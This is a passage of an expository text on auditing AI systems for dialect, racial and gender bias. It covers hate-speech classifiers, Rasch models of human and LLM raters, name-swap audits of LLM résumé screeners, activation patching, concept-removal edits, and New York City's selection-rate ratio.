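Models are also poor at imitating some writing styles. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models trying to write in this dialect often produced ungrammatical text and reinforced stereotypes. A grader that marks down such imitations might still treat real speakers of the dialect fairly. Starting with real essays by second-language writers and having a teacher correct the phrasing is probably safer, because correcting a text is easier than faking one. Swapping the name on a résumé avoids most of these difficulties, since it leaves the applicant's described experience unchanged.

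### Where style is part of the construct

Style is easiest to separate from content in mathematics, because an auditor can check that every version of an answer has the same equations and result. If these match, a lower mark for phrasing is an error.

Some written tests also exclude style from the construct. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient*, studied a test that asks students how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between two project leaders. It measures skills such as collaboration. GPT-5-series models look for signs of these skills in each response, and a regression turns the results into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real responses and scored them again:

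| Change to the response | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.11 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Reading level lowered from about grade 10 to grade 3 | 2.89 |
| Paired with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

The last row shows that the system responds to content. The small loss at the lowest reading level may not be a penalty for style, because those versions were also about a fifth shorter and may have left out some content. These are good results, but Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and random typing errors are very different from second-language phrasing. The system ignored style better than the essay graders did when they were simply told to. Looking for specific skills may have helped, but the system also used newer models.

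Style is harder to separate from content in an entrance essay, even for a college that cares only about argument. A wrong preposition can make the argument less clear by leaving readers unsure which of two events caused the other. To check for this, the auditor could ask different readers to list the writer's claims and reasons in each version, then keep only the pairs whose lists agree. Her results would then cover only differences in phrasing that don't obscure the argument, which are the differences the college wants the grader to ignore.

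Idiomatic English earns marks in a language test such as TOEFL, so the AI grader should give the unidiomatic version a lower mark, and the auditor checks only the size of the deduction. If trained raters deduct 3 marks for the rewrite and the AI grader deducts 8, the AI grader's deduction is 5 marks too large, provided the raters' deduction is fair.

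## Hate-speech classifiers: when the reference labels are biased

Hate-speech classifiers label messages as hateful, abusive or harmless, usually so that a social-media company can remove the harmful ones or send them to a moderator. Developers train and test these classifiers on messages that people have labelled. If those people's labels depend on a message's dialect as well as its meaning, an auditor who trusts the labels will misjudge the classifier.

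### Dialect bias in 2019 and 2026

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. A program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In the smaller collection, African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the larger one, it had a correlation of 0.35 with "abusive". Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its mistakes, taking the crowdworkers' labels as correct:

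| Classifier's mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller collection: "offensive" when the label was something else | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: "abusive" when the label was something else | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: harmless when the label was abusive, hateful or spam | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The last row shows that the classifier leaned towards "abusive" for African American English and towards "harmless" for the other dialect, so it was not simply worse at reading African American English. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same kind of bias in all of them.

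Those classifiers were much simpler than current language models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 language models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models labeled 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration, each written in both standard American English and African American English. Eighteen of the 19 labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 labeled them angry more often, by an average of 15.3 percentage points.

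The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all judged the same 20 pairs. If a few of the dialect versions happened to be harsher than the originals, most models' judgments would shift in the same direction.

Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers still flagged African American English more often than standard English, so replacing human annotators with language models didn't remove the disparity.

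Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that GPT-4-turbo changed its verdict on 8.5% of 3,000 sentences after another model rewrote them in African American English, and on 10.5% after a rewrite in British English. Verdicts flipped both from hateful to harmless and from harmless to hateful. The rewrites were also close to caricature (one begins "Blimey, mate"), so these totals mostly measure how unstable the verdicts are. The direction of the flips is more informative. Among sentences the tested models had first judged harmless, the African American and Jamaican versions were the most likely to be judged hateful.

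The evidence on language models supports the same conclusion as the 2019 evidence, but it is more limited, and developers have released newer models since these tests.

### Dialect as the irrelevant component

Here group membership (A) is the author's race, and the irrelevant component (A_Y) is the message's dialect. The message's true hatefulness replaces ability (Θ), and the classifier's verdict is the result (Y).

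Determinism clearly fails here because, as Sap and colleagues point out, many African Americans don't use African American English in every context, or at all, and some other people do use it. In their results, one classifier labeled 38.7% of tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 18.5% in white-aligned English. In a different collection, where users had reported their race, the figures were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. Some of the difference between the two gaps may come from the collections, but we would expect a smaller gap by race if race and dialect are only loosely related.

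An auditor can measure dialect directly, as with essay layout, but confounding remains because people may use the dialect more when joking with friends than when arguing about politics.

Hatefulness is harder to handle than essay quality because it can depend on who is speaking, while an essay's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. For example, some communities have reclaimed slurs that remain offensive when outsiders use them. A classifier given only the text must label identical messages the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them if only one is hateful. Giving the classifier more information about the conversation might help, but changing how it treats dialect would not. The auditor should therefore keep these messages separate from those whose meaning is clear from the words.

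### A shared bias disappears from the audit

No instrument measures hatefulness directly, so auditors usually compare messages that have the same human label. Suppose a collection has 1,000 messages in each dialect, and 100 in each are truly hateful. The annotators recognise all of these but also label 90 harmless messages in African American English as hateful because of friendly profanity.

A biased classifier has learned to flag exactly the messages that the annotators labelled hateful. A fair classifier flags only the truly hateful ones. The table shows how many messages each one flags:

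| Messages compared | Biased: African American | Biased: standard | Fair: African American | Fair: standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled hateful | 190 of 190 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 190 | 100 of 100 |
| Labelled harmless | 0 of 810 | 0 of 900 | 0 of 810 | 0 of 900 |
| Truly harmless | 90 of 900 | 0 of 900 | 0 of 900 | 0 of 900 |

An auditor can see only the first two rows. In those rows, the biased classifier treats the dialects identically, although it flags 10% of harmless messages in African American English and none in standard English. The fair classifier looks biased because it flags only 53% of the messages labelled hateful in African American English and all of those in standard English. The auditor would conclude that it is too lenient towards African American English. If the developer then retrained it on the labels, it would become the biased classifier.

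*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found a similar problem in medical images, which it calls the "Biased Ruler" effect. Flawed reference labels misrepresent a model's true disparities between groups. The researchers could show this because they also had better labels to compare with, but people may disagree about which hate-speech labels are better.

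A comparison based on biased labels can still reveal part of the bias if the classifier exaggerates it. Suppose the classifier flags 150 harmless messages in African American English, including the 90 that the annotators mislabeled. The auditor finds 60 false alarms among the 810 messages labeled harmless, or 7.4%, when the true rate is 150 out of 900, or 16.7%. The classifiers studied in 2019 may have exaggerated the bias in this way, since they showed a large gap even against the crowdworkers' own labels. One of the two collections began with a search for terms from a database of hate speech, which could have led the classifier to associate the dialect with those terms more strongly than the annotators did.

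How much bias a model picks up from its labels also depends on its inputs. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives this for models that score applications. In a simple case, the bias the model picks up equals the bias in the labels multiplied by how much the inputs reveal about group membership. If annotators' labels are biased by 10 points, and switching dialect raises the inferred probability that an author is African American from 20% to 80%, the model picks up 6 points of bias. Hiding the author's name would do little to reduce this, because the dialect is still in the text.

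Sap and colleagues partly avoid the labels by comparing how often a classifier flags tweets in each dialect overall. This assumes that tweets in both dialects are equally toxic on average, the same no-impact assumption that Suk and Lyu make about boys' and girls' algebra. The assumption holds in the invented data, so the biased classifier's flagging rates of 19% and 10% correctly reveal a problem. It is uncertain for real tweets, because a program that selects strongly dialectal tweets may also select a particular kind of conversation.

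An auditor who has only the labels can calculate how wrong they would have to be to change her conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for programs that predict reoffending, where the labels record arrests rather than crimes. They found that even small label biases could cast doubt on an audit's conclusions. In the invented example, the classifier shares all the annotators' errors, so each percentage point of harmless messages that the annotators mislabel hides one point of bias.

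### The Rasch model and differential rater functioning

A statistical model can also separate some of the differences between annotators from differences between the messages they rate. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a *Rasch model*, a standard tool in educational testing, to place human and AI raters on the same scale. The data come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social-media comments. Each rater answered ten questions per comment, ranging from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide.

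The model describes the choice between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability of choosing answer k, where higher answers mean more hatefulness. The hatefulness of comment n is θ_n, and δ_i is the difficulty of question i, which is high for the question about genocide because few comments call for genocide. The threshold τ_k is how hard it is to move up to answer k. The severity of rater j is α_j. Despite the name, a rater with higher severity is less ready to call a comment hateful.

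When a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, a rater at −0.49, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, has odds of e^0.49, or about 1.6 to 1, of choosing the more hateful one. For Llama 3.3 70B, at −1.27, the odds are about 3.6 to 1. Differences in severity also matter among AI judges of essays, but severity alone affects every group in the same direction.

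An *item-by-rater interaction* allows a rater to be more or less ready to flag comments on one question than the rater's general severity predicts. The model subtracts an extra term, μ_ij, for rater j on question i. *Differential rater functioning*, which is DIF with the rater in place of the test question, is the equivalent for groups of comments. The model subtracts β_jm for rater j on comments in group m, and a positive value means that the rater is less ready to call those comments hateful than the rater's general severity predicts.

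Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each, plus 5,990 comments for which most annotators agreed on the target. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings.

All nine models labeled text as hateful more readily than the median human. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to do so less readily (capability and severity had a correlation of 0.52, with higher severity meaning less readiness to flag).

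The interactions show that the models also interpret the questions differently from humans. All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech than their severity predicted. They were generally less likely to do so on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models labelled it violent, but 75% of humans and only 11% of models labelled it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the severe questions more literally.

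They tested differential rater functioning for 14 groups that the comments targeted, and found statistically significant differences in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target. All nine models had a lower threshold for hate speech in comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted, and most had a higher threshold for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher threshold and the less capable ones a lower threshold. These results concern whom a comment is about, so they can't show whether the models react to the author's dialect.

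### The assumption moves to the anchors

The same method could test dialect by letting m stand for the dialect of the comment. But the human scale would then be a problem. Suppose human raters react to African American English by adding 0.4 to the log-odds on every question. The model estimates a separate hatefulness for each comment, so it adds 0.4 to the estimates for those comments and fits the human ratings perfectly. Three language models would then get these results:

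| Language model's own reaction to the dialect | Estimated β | Odds ratio, e^β | How the model appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.4 | 1.49 | Too lenient |
| 0.4, like the human raters | 0 | 1.00 | Fair |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.67 | Too harsh, but by half the true amount |

This is the same problem as in the invented classifier audit, on a finer scale. The Rasch model still assumes fair labels, but the assumption is now in its anchors (the fixed values for comments and questions), so the model does not provide an independent measure of hatefulness. Checking how well the model fits would not reveal the shared reaction.

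In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used item response theory to compare the human raters in the same corpus. They found that raters were more likely to see hatefulness in comments about their own racial group. They call this "sensitivity" instead of bias because it is measured relative to the other annotators, and there may be no true label to compare with.

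Their finding suggests a possible explanation for the result about Muslims. If few of the human raters were Muslim, and religion affects ratings as race does here, the raters may have underestimated how hateful those comments were. The language models would then appear oversensitive even if their ratings were correct.

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the language models' ratings alone. It ranked comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of 0.916. But the correlation could be this high even if scores for comments in one dialect were systematically shifted. If language models share the bias that Törnberg found, a scale built from their ratings will have it too.

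The ten questions can partly address this problem. A rater who misreads friendly profanity might rate a comment as insulting without thinking it calls for violence. An auditor could check whether comments in African American English get higher insult ratings than standard-English comments with the same violence ratings. This assumes that dialect doesn't affect answers to the violence question, which seems easier to defend than assuming it doesn't affect answers to any of the ten. However, the violence question provides little information about the mild comments where most of the disagreement probably lies.

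### Better reference labels

Telling annotators about the dialect changes their labels. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets and told some of them the likely dialect. For tweets in African American English, workers said that a tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers without this information, 33.1% with it, and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. This is good evidence that the original labels depended on missing context, but it doesn't establish that the new ones are correct. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

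The same remedy backfired with language models. When Okpala and Cheng included the dialect in the prompt, the models assigned more African American English tweets to categories such as hate and abuse. An auditor therefore can't assume that instructions that help human annotators will also help AI annotators.

Annotators who speak the dialect need less explanation. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance et al., 2025) used three African American speakers of the dialect to label emotions in strongly dialectal tweets. Judged against these labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of strongly dialectal tweets, compared with 25% of the others. The three annotators generally saw more emotion in tweets than outsiders did, so a reluctance to see anger can't explain the gap. The outsiders' labels and the classifiers' outputs were also more closely associated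 with profanity than the three annotators' labels were. This is the pattern one would expect if outsiders and classifiers share a bias, although the study is about anger rather than hate, and three people can't represent a whole community.

Using several groups of annotators reveals such disagreements. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people judge whether 3,000 comments about immigration were racist. One person labeled 379 comments racist and another labeled 1,575. A statistical model sorted the annotators into two clusters and gave each comment a separate racism score for each cluster. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.60.

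An auditor could test a classifier against both sets of scores. If the classifier disadvantages a dialect under both, the finding doesn't depend on whose judgement she trusts, although both clusters could still share a bias. If the results differ, someone has to decide whose reading defines hatefulness. That decision matters because, as Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators' beliefs influence their labels. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

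Language models playing different kinds of people are not a substitute for these groups. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) found in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* that the biases of such personas differ significantly from those of human annotators.

Texts with an agreed meaning avoid much of the disagreement. HateCheck, a public test set, includes attacks paired with harmless sentences that use the same word, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) report that four older classifiers correctly labelled only 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with profanity. They also tested five open systems, including two current ones built for moderation, in eleven languages. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than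 an individual native speaker at telling hateful cases from harmless ones.

Such tests work best for clear cases, while annotators' bias probably matters most for ambiguous ones. Matched messages like Törnberg's can cover ambiguous cases too, because the auditor only has to know that both versions are equally hateful, not how hateful they are. Speakers of the dialect should confirm that the two versions in each pair are equally hateful.

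The auditor could also use those pairs to correct the Rasch scale. If the original human raters judged the pairs and scored the African American versions 0.4 higher on average, that difference would estimate how the raters react to the dialect. She could then subtract 0.4 from the hatefulness of every comment in that dialect before testing a language model, provided the raters react to real comments as they do to the pairs. The audit would rely on a few hundred pairs that speakers of the dialect had checked, and would no longer have to assume that the 11,143 annotators were fair.

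## Résumé screening: names, and group information inside the model

Some employers use language models to decide which job applicants to interview. In one respect these screeners are easier to audit than hate-speech classifiers, because no one has to label the correct answer. An auditor can submit the same résumé under two names, and if the model accepts only one version, the name caused the difference.

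Economists developed this method to test human employers for bias. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and randomly assigned each a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. A better résumé also raised the callback rate more for White-sounding names, so the bias was not uniform across résumés.

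Because the résumé stays fixed, measured qualifications are equal by design, and the auditor needs no anchor items. But swapping names tests only the last step between group membership and the decision. If discrimination at school or in earlier jobs weakened one group's résumés, both versions already reflect it.

### The perceived group as the treatment

Holland objected that race can't be a cause because nobody could assign it. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, answer by studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. An experimenter can change what an employer perceives by changing the name on a résumé.

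Greiner suggests in *Timing Is Everything* that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The analyst can hold constant anything settled before then, such as the applicant's degree, but later impressions may be effects of the treatment. Most résumés begin with the name, and most language models process text in order, so everything a model computes about degrees and jobs can depend on the name.

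*What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* argues that trying to separate the effects of race from those of other relevant features is misguided, because people often perceive them together. For example, an employer might interpret a two-year gap in a work history as a career break or as unemployment, depending on the applicant's name.

Language models show a similar pattern. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's group directly instead of using names. The models gave more weight to the same general skills when the candidate was female, Black or disabled. The objection is therefore a good one against dividing a name's effect into a race part and a qualifications part, but it doesn't undermine the total effect, which a name swap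 measures.

Names also convey more than race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) lists social status, regional origin and immigration cohort as examples. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured names associated with women and older people, as well as more popular and more stereotypically White names. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), models rated between 0% and 93% of Black-coded names as lower status, depending on the model, and no model rated any White-coded name that way.

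Using many names reduces the influence of any one of them. Suppose acceptance rates for names within a group have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With five names per group, the choice of names alone gives the gap between two groups' acceptance rates a standard error of about 1.3 points, however many résumés the auditor submits. With 40 names per group, as in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), that standard error falls to about 0.45 points.

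Adding more names doesn't remove the effect of a signal that correlates with race across the whole list. If a model takes off 5 points for names it associates with lower status, and those include 60% of the Black names and none of the White names, the average gap will be 3 points even if race itself has no effect. To separate the effect of race from that of status, the auditor would have to compare Black and White names that the model associates with the same status.

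She should also try cues other than names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

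*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether models that seem fair in a short prompt remain fair in a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks took just over 100 real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns, and asked the models to answer yes or no to interviewing each candidate. The realistic prompts added a company's name and a description of its culture taken from its careers page.

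Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on fair hiring. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model accepted Black candidates than White ones, averaged over the four instructions:

| Model | Short prompt | With Meta's careers page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
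| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

With Meta's page, the models also favoured women over men, by 0.3 to 6.8 points. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the page's diversity language caused the gaps, but the gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini stayed about the same after they deleted it.

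Part of the contrast between the columns comes from the acceptance rates. Mistral accepted 40% of candidates with the realistic prompt but 87% with the short one, which leaves little room for a gap. If the name effect had been as strong on the log-odds scale in the short prompt as in the realistic one, the gap in the short prompt would have been about 5 points for both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B. The actual gaps were 1.9 and −0.7, so the added text seems to have strengthened the effect.

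The anti-bias instructions didn't prevent the gaps. Gemini favoured Black candidates by 10.8 points even when instructed not to discriminate for or against historically disadvantaged groups. With the same instruction, Mistral's gap was 4.1 points, compared with 14.9 when it was instructed to check for hidden assumptions. But every prompt included an anti-bias instruction, as in Jadhav and colleagues' essay experiment, so the instructions may have reduced the gaps or, by drawing attention to race, contributed to them.

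Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the average racial gap to between 0 and 4 points in GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap rose again, to between 5 and 8 points, when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the bias. Karvonen and Marks also found no mention of either when they closely examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group.

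### Later audits

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level vacancies. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted profiles with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The 13 later models had either no significant gap or one favouring Black names, by up to 3.0 points. The gaps favouring Black names match the direction of the earlier finding but are much smaller. The claim that bias has reversed since 2023 is less secure, because GPT-3.5 was the only model from that year.

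Wang and colleagues also found that models selected Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White candidates. Women had a 13% advantage over men, and disabled candidates had a 6% disadvantage. To find the source of these effects, they compared ten models before and after *alignment training*, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. The training made the effects of being female or Black about five times as large.

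Before the training, the models barely responded to qualifications either. The weights on qualifications then grew to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their earlier size, so the weight on being female or Black grew by only about 10% to 50% relative to the weights on qualifications.

The main challenge comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In the yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 points in size, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2 in the direction the paper measured it. The models shortlisted 56% of job applicants,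 so a high acceptance rate can't explain the null result in hiring.

Some of the ranking tests were too obvious to be useful. When the four applications differed only in name, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked later what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. But the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applicants' qualifications also differed. They found no racial penalty in hiring as large as the one they were looking for, though the lending and triage tests were less precise.

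This doesn't refute the result for realistic prompts, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, and the older models had also shown little bias on those. The newer models may be fairer, or they may show the gap only when the prompt includes a careers page. Testing the newer models with and without Meta's text, and with and without an anti-bias instruction, would distinguish these explanations.

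### Activation patching

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called *activations*. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record all these numbers and change them during a run, which no one can do with a human subject.

The name can affect the decision only through the model's activations, so the activations are a complete set of mediators within the model. An auditor of past essays has to worry about mediators that nobody recorded, but here the difficulty is that the activations are numbers without labels such as "years of experience" or "probably a woman".

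*Activation patching* finds out which activations carry the effect of a name. It works as follows, with invented log-odds:

1. Run the model on Greg's résumé and record the log-odds of "yes", say 0.2.
2. Run it on Jamal's otherwise identical résumé and save the activations. The log-odds are 0.6.
3. Run Greg's résumé again, but at one chosen layer and token, replace the activations with those saved from Jamal's run. Let the model compute the rest as usual.
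4. Compare the results. If the log-odds rise to 0.5, that location can transmit 0.3 of the 0.4 difference.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

The third run gives the outcome for Greg with a mediator set to the value it takes for Jamal. Natural effects are defined using this quantity, but the auditor doesn't need to assume cross-world independence because she can run the same résumé under both names and combine the runs.

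A large model has too many activations to patch one at a time. Karvonen and Marks tried *attribution patching*, which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effects of many patches without running each one. They found signs that race and gender features were more influential in models that later became biased in realistic prompts. But they had few models and many ways to do the analysis, and they drew no firm conclusion.

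Patching can give misleading answers when a network has redundant pathways. Suppose either of two pathways is enough to raise Jamal's log-odds by 0.4, and having both adds nothing more:

| Activations replaced | Greg's run, with Jamal's activations | Jamal's run, with Greg's activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pathway | +0.4 | 0 |
| Second pathway | +0.4 | 0 |
| Both | +0.4 | −0.4 |

An auditor who patches one pathway at a time in Jamal's run will conclude that neither pathway matters. Doing the same in Greg's run and adding the results gives 0.8, twice the true effect. Patching in both directions, and patching several locations together, can reveal the redundancy.

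*Distributed coding* causes a different problem. If a thousand numbers each carry a thousandth of the signal, replacing one changes the log-odds by only 0.0004. Replacing all the numbers at a location transfers the whole signal, but also anything else the name changed there, such as how the model weighs Jamal's experience.

### Removing race and gender directions

*Concept removal* handles distributed coding better, because it looks for a pattern across all the numbers at a layer. Karvonen and Marks used a version called *affine concept editing*:

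1. Take a separate set of invented decision scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. This gives the race direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. When the model processes a résumé, move every activation vector v to that midpoint:

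v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the race direction. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), the group averages lie at 2 and 6, and v = (5, 5). The midpoint is 4 and v lies at 7, so the edit subtracts 3u. The result is v′ = (3.2, 2.6), which lies at 4. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender and applied both edits at every token and layer. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

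The edit needs access to a model's internals, so they tested it on the four open models. These are the acceptance rates with Meta's careers page in the prompt, averaged over the four instructions:

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
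| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The average racial gap fell below 1 point in all four models. The gender gaps also shrank where they had been large, for example from 6.8 points to 2.4 in Mistral.

After the edit, Mistral's acceptance rate for Black candidates fell to that of White candidates, which is the desired result if the model had been giving Black candidates a bonus. Gemma-3 12B's result is more worrying, because the edited model accepted both groups more often than it had accepted either before. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a gap doesn't require raising both rates above the higher of the two original rates. The edit probably also changed something else, such as how strictly the model judged candidates.

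Gemma-3 12B also lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the other models lost between 0.1 and 1.1. But a knowledge test is a poor check on a résumé screener. A better check would vary the candidates' qualifications and test whether the edited model still prefers the stronger candidates.

Deleting the names would be simpler than editing activations, but it would leave other clues to race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and listed membership of a college alumni group on each résumé. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory by about 7.6 points. Editing the activations reduced these gaps to about 2 points or less, even though the scenarios used to find the race direction hadn't signalled race through colleges.

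### Features that serve two purposes

Concept removal works best if group and qualifications lie along different directions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction for expertise by comparing activations for sentences typical of experts and of novices. Moving Gemma-2 2B's activations towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and moving them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. Where models' activations fell along this direction depended on relevant facts, such as whether a user worked in the field, but also on the user's income. The evidence on race and gender is less clear, because Fuentes and Mueller describe differences but also note beside their main results that they observed no significant ones.

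Suppose an experienced applicant is at 8 along such a direction and a novice is at 2, and a high-status name adds 1. Moving everyone to 5 removes the name's unfair advantage, but also the 6-point difference due to experience. In Suk and Lyu's terms, the direction belongs to neither the relevant nor the irrelevant component, just as coaching didn't. The auditor could instead run each résumé under both names and set its position to the average of the two. This would remove the name's advantage and keep the 6-point difference.

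The edit can also miss group information. Suppose two activations always have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, and each is positive half the time in both groups. Both groups then have the same averages, so subtracting one group's averages from the other's finds no direction, but a later layer can still recover gender by multiplying the two activations. A failed edit therefore doesn't prove that a model doesn't use gender.

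When an edit closes a gap, the name's effect in that model and on those prompts depended causally on the activations that the edit changed. This doesn't establish that the direction represents race alone, because it may also represent social status if the Black and White names used to find it differ in status. The college result makes the familiarity of particular names an unlikely explanation, but colleges can also signal status. Editing a separate status direction, and a random direction as a control, would help settle the question.

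Pushing activations along a direction is weaker evidence of how a model normally decides than closing an existing gap, because the push can change a decision through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Fuentes and Mueller cut Llama-3 8B's hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2% by pushing its activations away from expertise, but the model's ordinary hiring decisions relied on other attributes.

An internal difference may also have no effect on decisions. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a model can associate a surname with an elite university without favouring that surname in later decisions. Such an association is a reason to test more prompts, but it is not DIF unless the results also differ.

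### New York City's selection-rate ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias and to tell candidates about their use. The audit doesn't involve name swaps or activations. For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, it compares the groups' selection rates:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (selection rate of the most-selected group)

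For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The ratio doesn't adjust for qualifications, and the law sets no minimum for it.

The invented college's pass rates of 65% and 45% give a ratio of 45/65, or 0.69, whether the gap came from ability or from a biased grader.

The ratio can also hide a bias. Suppose a screener favours one group's names, which raises that group's selection rate by 10 percentage points, but the group's résumés are weaker on average, which lowers the rate by 10 points. The groups' selection rates are then equal and the ratio is 1, but swapping the names would reveal the 10-point gap. Pooling different jobs can also hide bias if a tool favours one group for warehouse work and another for office work. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study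 of how tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

A name swap has the opposite weakness. If a screener rejects everyone with a gap in their work history, swapping names will show no bias, even if the rule excludes far more women than men and has nothing to do with the job. The ratio would show that fewer women got through. An employer could reasonably use both, then check whether the requirements behind any remaining difference are necessary for the job.

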